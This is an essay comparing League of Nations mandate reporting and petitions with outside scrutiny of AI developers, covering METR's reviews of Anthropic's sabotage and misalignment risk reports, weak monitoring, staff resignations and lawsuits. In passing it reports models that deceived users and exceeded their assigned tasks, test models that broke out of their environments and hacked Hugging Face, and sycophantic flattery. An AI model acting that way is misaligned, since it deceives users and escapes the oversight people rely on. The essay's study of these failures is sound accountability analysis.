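Anthropic has gone further than its competitors in letting an outsider criticise its reports, starting with a trial run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties that the company's own policy might later impose. Anthropic published it with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR staff read unredacted drafts and asked employees questions.

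The reviews became regular in 2026 and led to some corrections. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to catch a badly misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic sent METR a revised version, which METR expected it to publish.

METR's next review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models taking over research and development, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence, including its own tests, had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence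 alone. METR again expected changes to the public text. Outside review of this kind can therefore improve a report, though METR's reviews do not show that Anthropic ran its models differently afterwards.

Anthropic published its next full report, which was 186 pages long, in mid-August 2026. The cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also admitted that a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists other admissions, including that in one case agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring, and that in another the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. No governing power volunteered much information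 of this kind to the Mandates Commission.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its case on misalignment. The first is that the company's models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could hide from their testers. Others are that severe misalignment was unlikely to have escaped the company's checks, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably stop much of the harm if it had. The argument is layered so that it may still hold if one layer fails.

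METR's review of this section of Anthropic's report appeared on 20 October. METR had not seen Anthropic's systems or talked through its records. It worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had cut from the public one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after reading Anthropic's comments.

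In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Based on the withheld examples, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published version suggests.

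The reason for agreeing matters because limited capability is the one protection that every new model weakens. If METR is right, Anthropic could use the same methods next time, reach the same reassuring conclusion and be wrong, and its readers would have no warning. The remark about monitoring is also the best direct evidence that cuts to a public report can mislead readers, because the reviewers could compare both versions.

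By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had changed the terms. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access much like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six evaluators had moved into Anthropic and that the company could not veto what they published. Anthropic did keep the right to demand redaction of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

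That right mattered in November, when METR published two more studies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

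In October, METR had seen one document and Anthropic had redacted nothing. METR had seen far more material by November, but the public could check less of it. The November arrangement is close to the private advice that Sir Francis Bell wanted from the Mandates Commission. Anthropic has a better reason for confidentiality than sparing a government embarrassment, and METR can disclose that a redaction took place and whether a finding depended on it, but readers still have to take METR's word.

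*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR was not a real check because it has too few people, its staff have close social ties to people at the AI companies, it shares a research centre with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. The point about access is true. The concern about close ties is also reasonable, but the retired governors on the Mandates Commission showed that such ties need not lead to compliance. METR also told the public that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, which an evaluator that wanted only to please the company would not have done.

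Other developers have been less open, although in early 2026 Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the study.

### Whether a published standard binds the company that wrote it

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. OpenAI cancelled the release even though it had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially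 on work without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is also the best example of a developer holding itself to a safety standard at real cost, and it shows that internal tests can stop a release. It is much less certain that oversight influenced the decision. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so no outsider had any control. The company also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers who let an AI agent into their accounts do not want one that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The delay was short too, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The public learned of the decision from a newspaper before the company confirmed it. A published standard may have made it harder for OpenAI's managers to approve the model,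 but showing that would require internal records.

Companies have also loosened their own commitments. In April 2025, the day before it released its o3 model, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The new clause came with conditions, including a public acknowledgement of the change, and there is no sign that OpenAI used it for o3. Anthropic's change the following month is more troubling. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated its stricter security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee bent on theft, from the list of attackers that the standard had to withstand. Perhaps no company could have met the older wording, but Anthropic had made the promise for models dangerous enough to need it, and narrowed it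 just before it first applied.

Anthropic made a bigger change in early 2026, when the third version of its framework dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin included this in a list of nine complaints about the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its model Mythos and applying very strict filters on biology. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

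Amodei's argument has some merit, since a rule written in 2023 may not suit the models of 2026, and a company that could never revise its rules would write vaguer ones. But a commitment to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping is inconvenient. Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons with its August report. Even if both changes were improvements, they make it harder to compare one report with the next.

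A developer can amend its safety framework whenever it likes, whereas the colonial powers needed the League Council's agreement to amend a mandate. Because developers publish their frameworks, critics can and do compare the old and new versions. This discourages changes but does not prevent them.

### What the League's reporting cycle had

The Mandates Commission used a common questionnaire, so its members could easily see when an answer was missing and could compare Nauru's answers on labour with Samoa's. AI developers choose their own headings, so Stelling and colleagues had to devise 65 criteria before they could compare twelve safety frameworks. Google could mention "external testers" without naming them because no questionnaire required it to identify them.

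Reports to the League were also due on a fixed date, whatever was happening in the territory, so anyone could tell when a government was late. A system card is due when a company releases a model, and Google's use of the word "experimental" showed how easily a company can dispute when a release has happened. Anthropic's risk reports, in February and August, come closest to a fixed schedule. But Anthropic chose those months, and its August report listed a change to its rules on the dates a report must cover.

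The biggest difference is that the Commission questioned witnesses on the record. New Zealand's high commissioners had to answer in person, and the Commission printed even their bad answers. METR's staff can now question Anthropic's employees every day and probably learn more than the Commission ever did from a high commissioner, but they do so by invitation and nobody publishes the exchange. When South Africa sent no one in 1922, the public record showed its absence. If a developer declines to answer a question from METR or a journalist, the public may never learn of the question.

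## Petitions from people under mandate and trusteeship

The Mandates Commission worked mostly from governments' own reports. Its one source not written by a governing power was petitions, the complaints or requests that people living under a mandate could send to the League. Petitions began to arrive soon after the war, from inhabitants and from organisations in Europe, and the League had to decide what to do with them.

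### The League's rules of 1923

Britain proposed a procedure for handling petitions in 1922, and the League Council adopted a version of it on 31 January 1923. The United Nations' *The Right of Petition* (1950) reprints the text. Inhabitants had to submit their petition to the government they were complaining about, which added its comments and sent both to the League. If they wrote to the League directly, its secretariat returned the petition and told them to resubmit it through the government. Outsiders, such as a charity in London, could write straight to the League. The Commission's chairman set aside anything obviously trivial and gave the government six months to comment on the rest.

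The petitions then waited for the Commission's next session. One member usually studied a petition together with the government's comments and wrote a report on it, and the Commission decided which cases to send to the Council. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Eighteenth Session* (1930) include reports by Lord Lugard on petitions from the Rehoboth community in South West Africa, by the Japanese member Sakenobe on a British charity's complaint about the treatment of Bushmen there, and by Daniel van Rees on an oil company's complaints about Iraq. The session was private except for part of the first meeting, but the League published the minutes.

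In 1925 the Commission added limits, refusing to consider anonymous petitions, repeats with nothing new in them, or complaints incompatible with the mandate itself. It also refused to act as a court of appeal, but it would still consider whether a law, or the lack of one, broke the terms of the mandate.

In 1926, after petitions over the French shelling of Damascus, the Commission raised the question of hearing petitioners in person, telling the Council that it sometimes could not judge a complaint from documents alone. All the governing powers opposed the idea. They said hearings would turn the Commission into a court, weaken their authority and encourage troublemakers. The Council agreed with them in March 1927, but left open the possibility of an exception in a special case. Members of the Commission often met petitioners privately, always explaining that the meeting was unofficial.

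### Petitions from the African mandates

In *Supervising Imperialism*, Hibbeln (2013) found just over fifty petitions from the class B mandates in Africa between 1920 and 1939. Most came from literate communities and chiefs in French Togo and French Cameroon, and none of the petitions changed a mandate.

Hibbeln gives no success rate, but he says that, with few exceptions, local governments dealt successfully with the smaller complaints, such as those about land use or borders, before the Commission considered them. The roundabout procedure may have helped by giving officials months to settle a matter and then tell Geneva it was closed. Any such settlement was a remedy in a single case, the second grade of constraint, and the League may well have done more good this way than its own decisions suggest. But an official could also close a case by pressing the petitioner to drop it, which would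 have looked much the same from Geneva.

Broader complaints failed. The Duala, a trading people on the coast of French Cameroon, had lost land to the Germans, and France kept it as state property. In December 1929 about fifty of them signed a seventeen-page petition, written in German, with dozens of pages of supporting material. They asked the League to end the mandate and protect Cameroon as a neutral, independent country. The French commissioner, Théodore Marchand, told his ministry that the Duala had neither the energy nor the intelligence to produce the petition, and suggested that a German agent was behind it. The French government told the League that the petitioners had pointed to nothing specific.

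Leopoldo Palacios, the one member who had recognised a national movement in Samoa, reported on the Duala petition and found that discussing its demands would be "contrary to all our principles and all our rules of procedure". The Commission applied the same principle to white settlers who petitioned for Tanganyika to join Kenya, rejecting the idea case by case at first and later automatically.

The Duala then hired an agent in Paris, Vincent Ganty, who complained that officials were harassing people who had supported the 1929 petition. A petition of August 1931 described how police had shot several women during a protest in Duala against a new poll tax. France replied six months later that a gendarme's shotgun had accidentally wounded nine women, one of them seriously. Hibbeln notes that the gendarme received only a reprimand. The women got no redress from Geneva, but France had to put its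 version of the shooting on record, where others could challenge it.

France could also be very slow to forward petitions. It sent on one from Duala chiefs in June 1931, twenty-two months after they wrote it. None of the petitions attacking French rule in Cameroon reached the League Council.

Outsiders did little better once the Commission took up their case. M. J. Fortie, an American writer who had owned a rubber plantation in Tanganyika, petitioned three times in 1935. He argued that Britain was using taxes to force Africans to work for Europeans, and he asked for an impartial observer. Britain replied almost line by line. The Dutch member who reported on the case, Baron van Asbeck, recommended that the Commission declare itself satisfied, partly because he had read Britain's "admirable annual report" for that year. Relying on the annual report defeated much of the purpose of a petition,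 which was to give the Commission something to check that report against.

### Samoa and Olaf Nelson

The best-supported petition of the League period came from Western Samoa. The Mau, the mass movement against New Zealand's rule, began in 1926 as an alliance of Samoans and European residents. Its most prominent leader, Olaf Nelson, was one of the richest men in the islands and the main trader in copra, or dried coconut. His father was a Swedish trader and his mother a Samoan of high rank, and the administration classed him as a European. He argued that Samoans were perfectly capable of governing themselves.

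New Zealand set up a royal commission to investigate the unrest, and in 1927 its parliament passed a law that allowed deportations. The government then announced that it would deport Nelson, a newspaper editor named Gurr and a merchant named Smyth. The charge against Nelson was that he headed the Mau, according to Newton Rowe's *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods* (1930). Rowe had himself petitioned the League about Samoa. New Zealand exiled Nelson from Samoa, where he was born, for five years.

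Nelson's own pamphlet, *Samoa at Geneva* (1928), says that 7,982 of about 8,500 adult men in the territory (94 per cent) signed the Samoans' petition. Susan Pedersen, interviewed by Shenk in *Booked*, puts the figure at 90 per cent and says the men were asking for self-government. New Zealand forwarded the petition, as the rules required. The League had received it by 25 May 1928, according to the Evening Post's *Samoan Petition* (1928), less than three weeks before the Commission met.

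Nelson travelled to Geneva with a power of attorney to represent the Samoans. He gave every member of the Commission a written reply to statements that New Zealand's representative, Sir James Parr, had made at an earlier session, and asked to be heard. The Commission refused to hear him or let him attend. It did hear Parr again, along with Sir George Richardson, the former administrator whom the petitions blamed for the unrest. Nelson accepted that nobody might be personally at fault under the rules, but he thought it a serious anomaly that only one side could speak.

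Rowe's book, *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods*, also prints the Commission's verdict that the petitioners had proved no important charge and had shown nothing contrary to the mandate. The Commission said it could not "too strongly condemn" Nelson and his associates, who in its view had worked on "an impressionable people" out of personal ambition. It conceded that Richardson had perhaps not always shown enough psychological insight. It was more troubled that he had lacked the means to enforce the law, and it was glad to hear that his successor had them.

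This was poor judgment, because it implied that Nelson had misled about nineteen in every twenty Samoan men. The Commission relied heavily on New Zealand's own inquiry and dismissed Nelson's personal petition and the mass petition in identical words. Pedersen calls the treatment of Nelson one of the most shameful episodes in the history of the mandates. New Zealand had already deported him, but the Commission gave international approval to the government that had done so.

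Samoans kept petitioning after the verdict, and women took over running the Mau when the men went into hiding. In December 1929 New Zealand police shot and killed several chiefs, including Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III, during a peaceful demonstration. There is no evidence that the Commission's verdict led to the shooting, but it had given New Zealand no reason for restraint.

Relations improved only after New Zealand's Labour Party won the 1935 election. *A Goodwill Mission?* (Akeli Amaama, 2019) describes how the new government sent two members of parliament to Samoa in June 1936. They agreed to stop treating the Mau as a seditious organisation and to abolish the administrator's power to banish people from their villages and cancel chiefly titles. They also wrote off £28,786 in unpaid taxes. Nelson, whom New Zealand had exiled again in 1934, came home that July.

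The change of government is the obvious explanation for all this. Labour's former leader, Harry Holland, had published a pamphlet supporting the Mau in 1928. But the mandate did give the new ministers a useful argument. When European planters asked for more Chinese labourers, one of the visitors replied that the mandate required New Zealand to protect Samoans from exploitation. The reforms were limited. The delegation proposed raising the number of Samoans on the legislative council from two to four, far short of self-government, and Akeli Amaama argues that New Zealand's paternalism continued. A Samoan petition to the UN in 1946 got a much quicker response.

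### Petitions at the United Nations

The Trusteeship Council corrected the worst faults of the League procedure. Petitioners could write directly to the UN, give a petition to a visiting mission, or ask to address the Council in person. The secretary-general could set aside only petitions that were "manifestly inconsequential", and had to give the Council a list of them. Petitioners could also ask for independence without being out of order, because the Charter named independence as a possible goal.

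A committee, later a standing one, examined individual grievances and drafted a resolution on each. It normally began by referring the petitioner to the government's comments, and added a recommendation if it thought one necessary. It still left court cases to the courts, but the Council could consider a complaint that a law conflicted with the Charter or the trusteeship agreement, even if a local court had already applied that law.

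The Council soon had far more petitions than it could handle. By August 1959 it had dealt with 3,956 individually, according to the United Nations digest. It had received another 12,276 that were anonymous or raised general questions. It normally considered the general ones only when it examined the territory's annual report. Hearings were much rarer. In 1955 and 1956 the Council granted six requests and rejected eight, and over the next three years it granted eleven of fifteen. The digest doesn't record how many petitioners got what they asked for.

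The Ewe people were among the first to use the new rules. A colonial border divided their homeland between French Togoland on one side and British Togoland and the Gold Coast on the other, and their leaders petitioned for a single administration. In December 1947 one of them, Sylvanus Olympio, became the first petitioner to address the Trusteeship Council in person. Britain and France kept the border but offered a joint commission to ease the problems it caused.

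The campaign kept the question before the UN for a decade. A visiting mission to the two Togolands in 1955 received more than 200,000 communications, according to the United Nations digest for those years. Most contained slogans or short statements for or against unification, and the mission passed on fewer than 100 as formal petitions. In a 1956 plebiscite, the majority in British Togoland voted to join the Gold Coast, which became independent as Ghana the next year. French Togoland became independent in 1960 under Olympio. The Ewe petitions probably helped bring about UN-supervised voting, but the Ewe remained divided between two countries.

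### The mass petitions from French Cameroon

The largest test of the system came from French Cameroon. A nationalist party, the Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC), wanted independence and reunification with the British part of the country. France banned it in July 1955, after riots that spring. A visiting mission that arrived that autumn refused communications sent through banned organisations, which then went to UN headquarters in New York, mostly in large packages. These and others that the mission had been unable to read one by one totalled more than 33,000.

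The Council asked Australia and India to sort through the petitions. About 630 contained specific personal complaints, and the Council treated 506 of these as petitions for individual examination. It said it would take the general ones into account when it next examined conditions in the territory. In 1957 it set up a committee to classify petitions. The committee reviewed 1,131 that were already waiting, nearly all from French Cameroon, and kept 173 for individual examination and ruled 547 inadmissible. Some sorting was unavoidable with so many petitions, but it meant that most petitioners never had their own case examined.

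Britain and France then stopped the procedure altogether for the UPC by each announcing that it would not comment on petitions from the party or its members. The committee worked from the governments' comments, so it left 82 petitions unexamined at one session in early 1958 and another 59 in the summer of 1959. The Soviet delegate said the committee had also passed resolutions on more than 700 others without examining them properly, because France had failed to cooperate. France replied that it had looked into the complaints, and the committee's chairman said the committee had followed the rules. The Council reported the unexamined petitions to the General Assembly but could not make either government comment.

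The historian Meredith Terretta, who has studied this episode from the petitioners' side, shows that the UPC's local committees and its women's organisation made petition-writing part of their everyday political work, and that the writers drew on the UN Charter and the language of human rights. On her account, the petitions mattered even when the Council did not act on them, because people learned to see a local beating or arrest as part of a national struggle and a breach of international promises.

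### The Marshall Islanders' petition of 1954

The Marshall Islands belonged to the Pacific territory that the United States governed as a strategic trust. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and the fallout reached inhabited islands. The Americans evacuated more than 200 people, many of whom had radiation burns or other symptoms. In April a group of Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN for an immediate end to the tests. They asked the United States, if the tests were absolutely necessary, to move people to safety first, teach them how to protect themselves and pay for what they lost.

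The Trusteeship Council took up the petition within three months, which was very fast by its standards. It expressed regret and recommended precautions in case the United States went on testing, but did not ask for the tests to stop. The United States promised medical care and compensation, and held more test series in the islands in 1956 and 1958. The petition may have contributed to those promises, but the United States was already under pressure because the fallout had also injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and caused an international outcry. When the Council granted two hearings about the Pacific territory in 1958, the American delegate asked that the speakers keep to the welfare of the inhabitants and avoid matters before other UN bodies. This would probably have excluded general arguments about nuclear weapons.

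### Redress, replies and political movements

Petitions were a poor way to obtain redress. Hibbeln blames the outlook that the Mandates Commission shared with the governing powers, which made any request for serious change seem unreasonable to both. This explains the League's record better than the UN's, because half the members of the Trusteeship Council governed no trust territory, and some of them, including the Soviet Union, argued for the petitioners. The Council still could not investigate most complaints without the governing power's help, and it could not order a remedy.

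Pedersen takes a more favourable view of what petitions did. In her interview with Shenk, she says that the League's publicity was meant to show how well the Allies governed but ended up broadcasting their subjects' grievances. Governments could win militarily but lose diplomatically, and some eventually decided that staying was not worth it. This is plausible, but the claim covers the whole system over decades, and it is hard to separate the effect of petitions from that of revolts, war and expense.

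There is much firmer evidence that petitions forced governments to reply. France would have had little reason to explain the shooting in Duala to an international body if nobody had petitioned about it. Replies like this count as fuller disclosure, even when evasive.

The evidence that petitions built political movements is mixed. Almost every Samoan man supported the Mau before the Commission considered its petition, so the signatures are better evidence of the movement's strength than of the League's effect on it. Terretta's case for Cameroon is stronger, because writing petitions there was itself a way of organising people.

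Petitioning could also be dangerous. Under the League's rules, the government saw a complaint before anyone in Geneva did. The UN removed that step, but its committee still sent petitions, with the petitioners' names, to the government for comment. When the UN's letters to banned groups in Cameroon came back undelivered, the secretary-general took up a French proposal to write to the individual signatories instead. The League rejected anonymous petitions, and the UN accepted them but did not examine them individually, so anyone who wanted an answer to a personal complaint had to let the government know who they were.

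## Complaints from staff, users and the public about AI developers

The League's rules obliged a government to comment on most petitions from people under its mandate. Someone with a grievance about an AI developer can complain to many people and organisations, but few of them have to reply. Staff can see internal evidence but may risk their careers by describing it. Users and their families know what a model produced, but rarely why. Other people bear risks from models they did not choose to use, and usually have no inside knowledge or contract with the company.

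### Staff who resign in public

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements required departing staff never to disparage the company, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign, although the shares made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth. More safety staff left in May, including Jan Leike, who said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

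The news site Vox revealed the exit terms on 17 May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day, and within a week the company told former staff that it would not enforce the clause or take back their shares. The policy changed so quickly that publicity was almost certainly the reason. The change probably also made later criticism less risky.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years training models, the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed they must reach superintelligence before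 someone less careful did. Coxon did not call the safety work fake, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought it was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, and that private firms should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he was hard to dismiss as self-interested. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he was also criticising. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about where the race would lead, so he had no specific breach for an inspector to check.

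Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Two senior Anthropic researchers responded in their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, said Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. These replies were probably more informative than the resignation, because both men still worked at Anthropic and Hubinger was in charge of work on the problem he described.

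Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew as the chief executives of leading developers called for a slowdown. Similar earlier warnings had attracted much less notice. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week in February 2026, some with public warnings.

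Events over the summer are one likely reason for the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that models under test had broken out of their test environments and into real computer systems. One of OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter calling for ways to slow down automated AI development.

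The companies paused some of their tests after the break-outs, weeks before Coxon resigned, so the pause was not a response to his resignation. OpenAI started training a more powerful model on 28 August, despite the letter. If Coxon's post had any effect, it was most likely on the chief executives' statements, which called for a slowdown, a much easier step than carrying one out.

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Outsiders rely on such reports. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he announced his resignation and wrote that the company's "culture is broken". He argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures",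 and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays these passages and says he cited the Hugging Face breach. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This was a very general answer, and the man it was addressed to had spent years writing detailed ones for the company. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared, so the essay did not cause that decision, and there is no sign that OpenAI later changed anything because of it.

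### Users and bereaved families

Users got a much faster response in April 2025. On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and people soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. On 2 May it explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its measured results and a trial with users looked good. The company promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

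No court or regulator was involved. Complaints led OpenAI to fix the fault in three days, make an unusually frank disclosure and promise a change of policy. It helped that anyone could reproduce the fault and that OpenAI could simply restore the previous version. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to fix a product that its customers were mocking.

Customers do not always want the safer product, though. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested at losing a model they had become attached to, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Later that month, a family sued OpenAI over a death they blamed on the same model.

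Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April. His parents found his long conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI admitted the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It promised parental controls on 2 September and launched them on 29 September. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.

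The lawsuit is the best explanation for that promise, which came a week after the filing. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened its inquiry into chatbots and children later, on 11 September, and the boy's father testified to the Senate on 16 September. No judge had ruled when the promise was made, so the pressure came from the prospect of damages and from the publicity around the suit. These are difficult to separate, since newspapers around the world reported the conversations quoted in the complaint.

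A court played a more direct part at Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had died by suicide, sued the company in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case, so the company faced a possible trial. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended chats, giving up part of its business. By then it also faced the FTC's inquiry and a Senate bill, so the judge's decision was only one of several pressures. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle with several families before any verdict.

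OpenAI answered the Raine family's suit in November 2025. It denied responsibility, said Adam had broken its terms of use, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Like France's explanation of the shooting in Duala, the reply was defensive but put on record a version of events that others could contest.

Many more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists thirteen filed over two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they treat its models' flattery as a way of keeping users dependent.

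The states cite warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. A public warning can therefore cost a company money later even if it changes nothing inside the company. This may be the main practical effect of resignations like Robinson's.

### People who did not choose the risk

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Most people who might be harmed by a far worse failure have no dealings with the company responsible, so they have little to complain about until something happens to them. A suit over the Hugging Face incident reached a California court in November 2026, according to *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026).

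On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued on broader grounds, asking a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their argument that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers, in breach of California's unfair competition law. The complaint quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger.

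That law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property, which is probably why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. This argument is an awkward way to raise the possible loss of human control over AI, and a judge may reject it. By contrast, a British charity could petition the League about the treatment of Bushmen in South West Africa without having lost anything itself.

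State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesman then said the company had paused training of its strongest models and would resume only after adding safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November.

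Florida's motion got OpenAI to describe the pause publicly and state a condition for ending it, though the company decides for itself when it has met that condition. It is unclear whether the motion also caused the pause, which would make the pause a major concession. The spokesman did not say that it had, and OpenAI had other reasons to stop, including the summer's break-outs and the poor test results of GPT-6.1 Astra.

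### Where else a complaint can go

Staff can complain internally. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and in 2024 published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised in its safety framework that staff could report breaches of the framework anonymously. Neither company routinely publishes how many reports it receives or how it responds, so outsiders cannot judge whether these channels work. Staff also have reason to be careful about complaining outside these channels. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though there is no known connection with Robinson's departure.

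Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs. It had 233 incidents for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The OECD's monitor gathers its cases from news stories. Its entry on Coxon's resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), has a summary written by AI. Such databases are useful for spotting patterns, but they depend heavily on what journalists notice, and developers don't have to respond to entries.

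Americans can also complain to the FTC, which does not resolve individual cases. Wired obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Many were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, and a handful described delusions or paranoia. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The number of official complaints is therefore a very poor measure of how many users are in serious trouble, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

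Some newer channels have a basis in law. California's emergency services office must give developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents. It must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The EU AI Office opened an encrypted, anonymous channel for whistleblowers in November 2025 and can use its legal powers to follow up on what it learns. The AI Act also gives companies that build products on a developer's model the right to complain to the AI Office.

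Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have no comparable duty. An OpenAI employee could write to either institute, and its staff could raise the matter with the company, but no law requires the institute to reply to the employee or the company to reply to the institute. Both institutes learn about models mainly from their own tests and from developers, so they lack the independent source of information that petitions gave the Mandates Commission.

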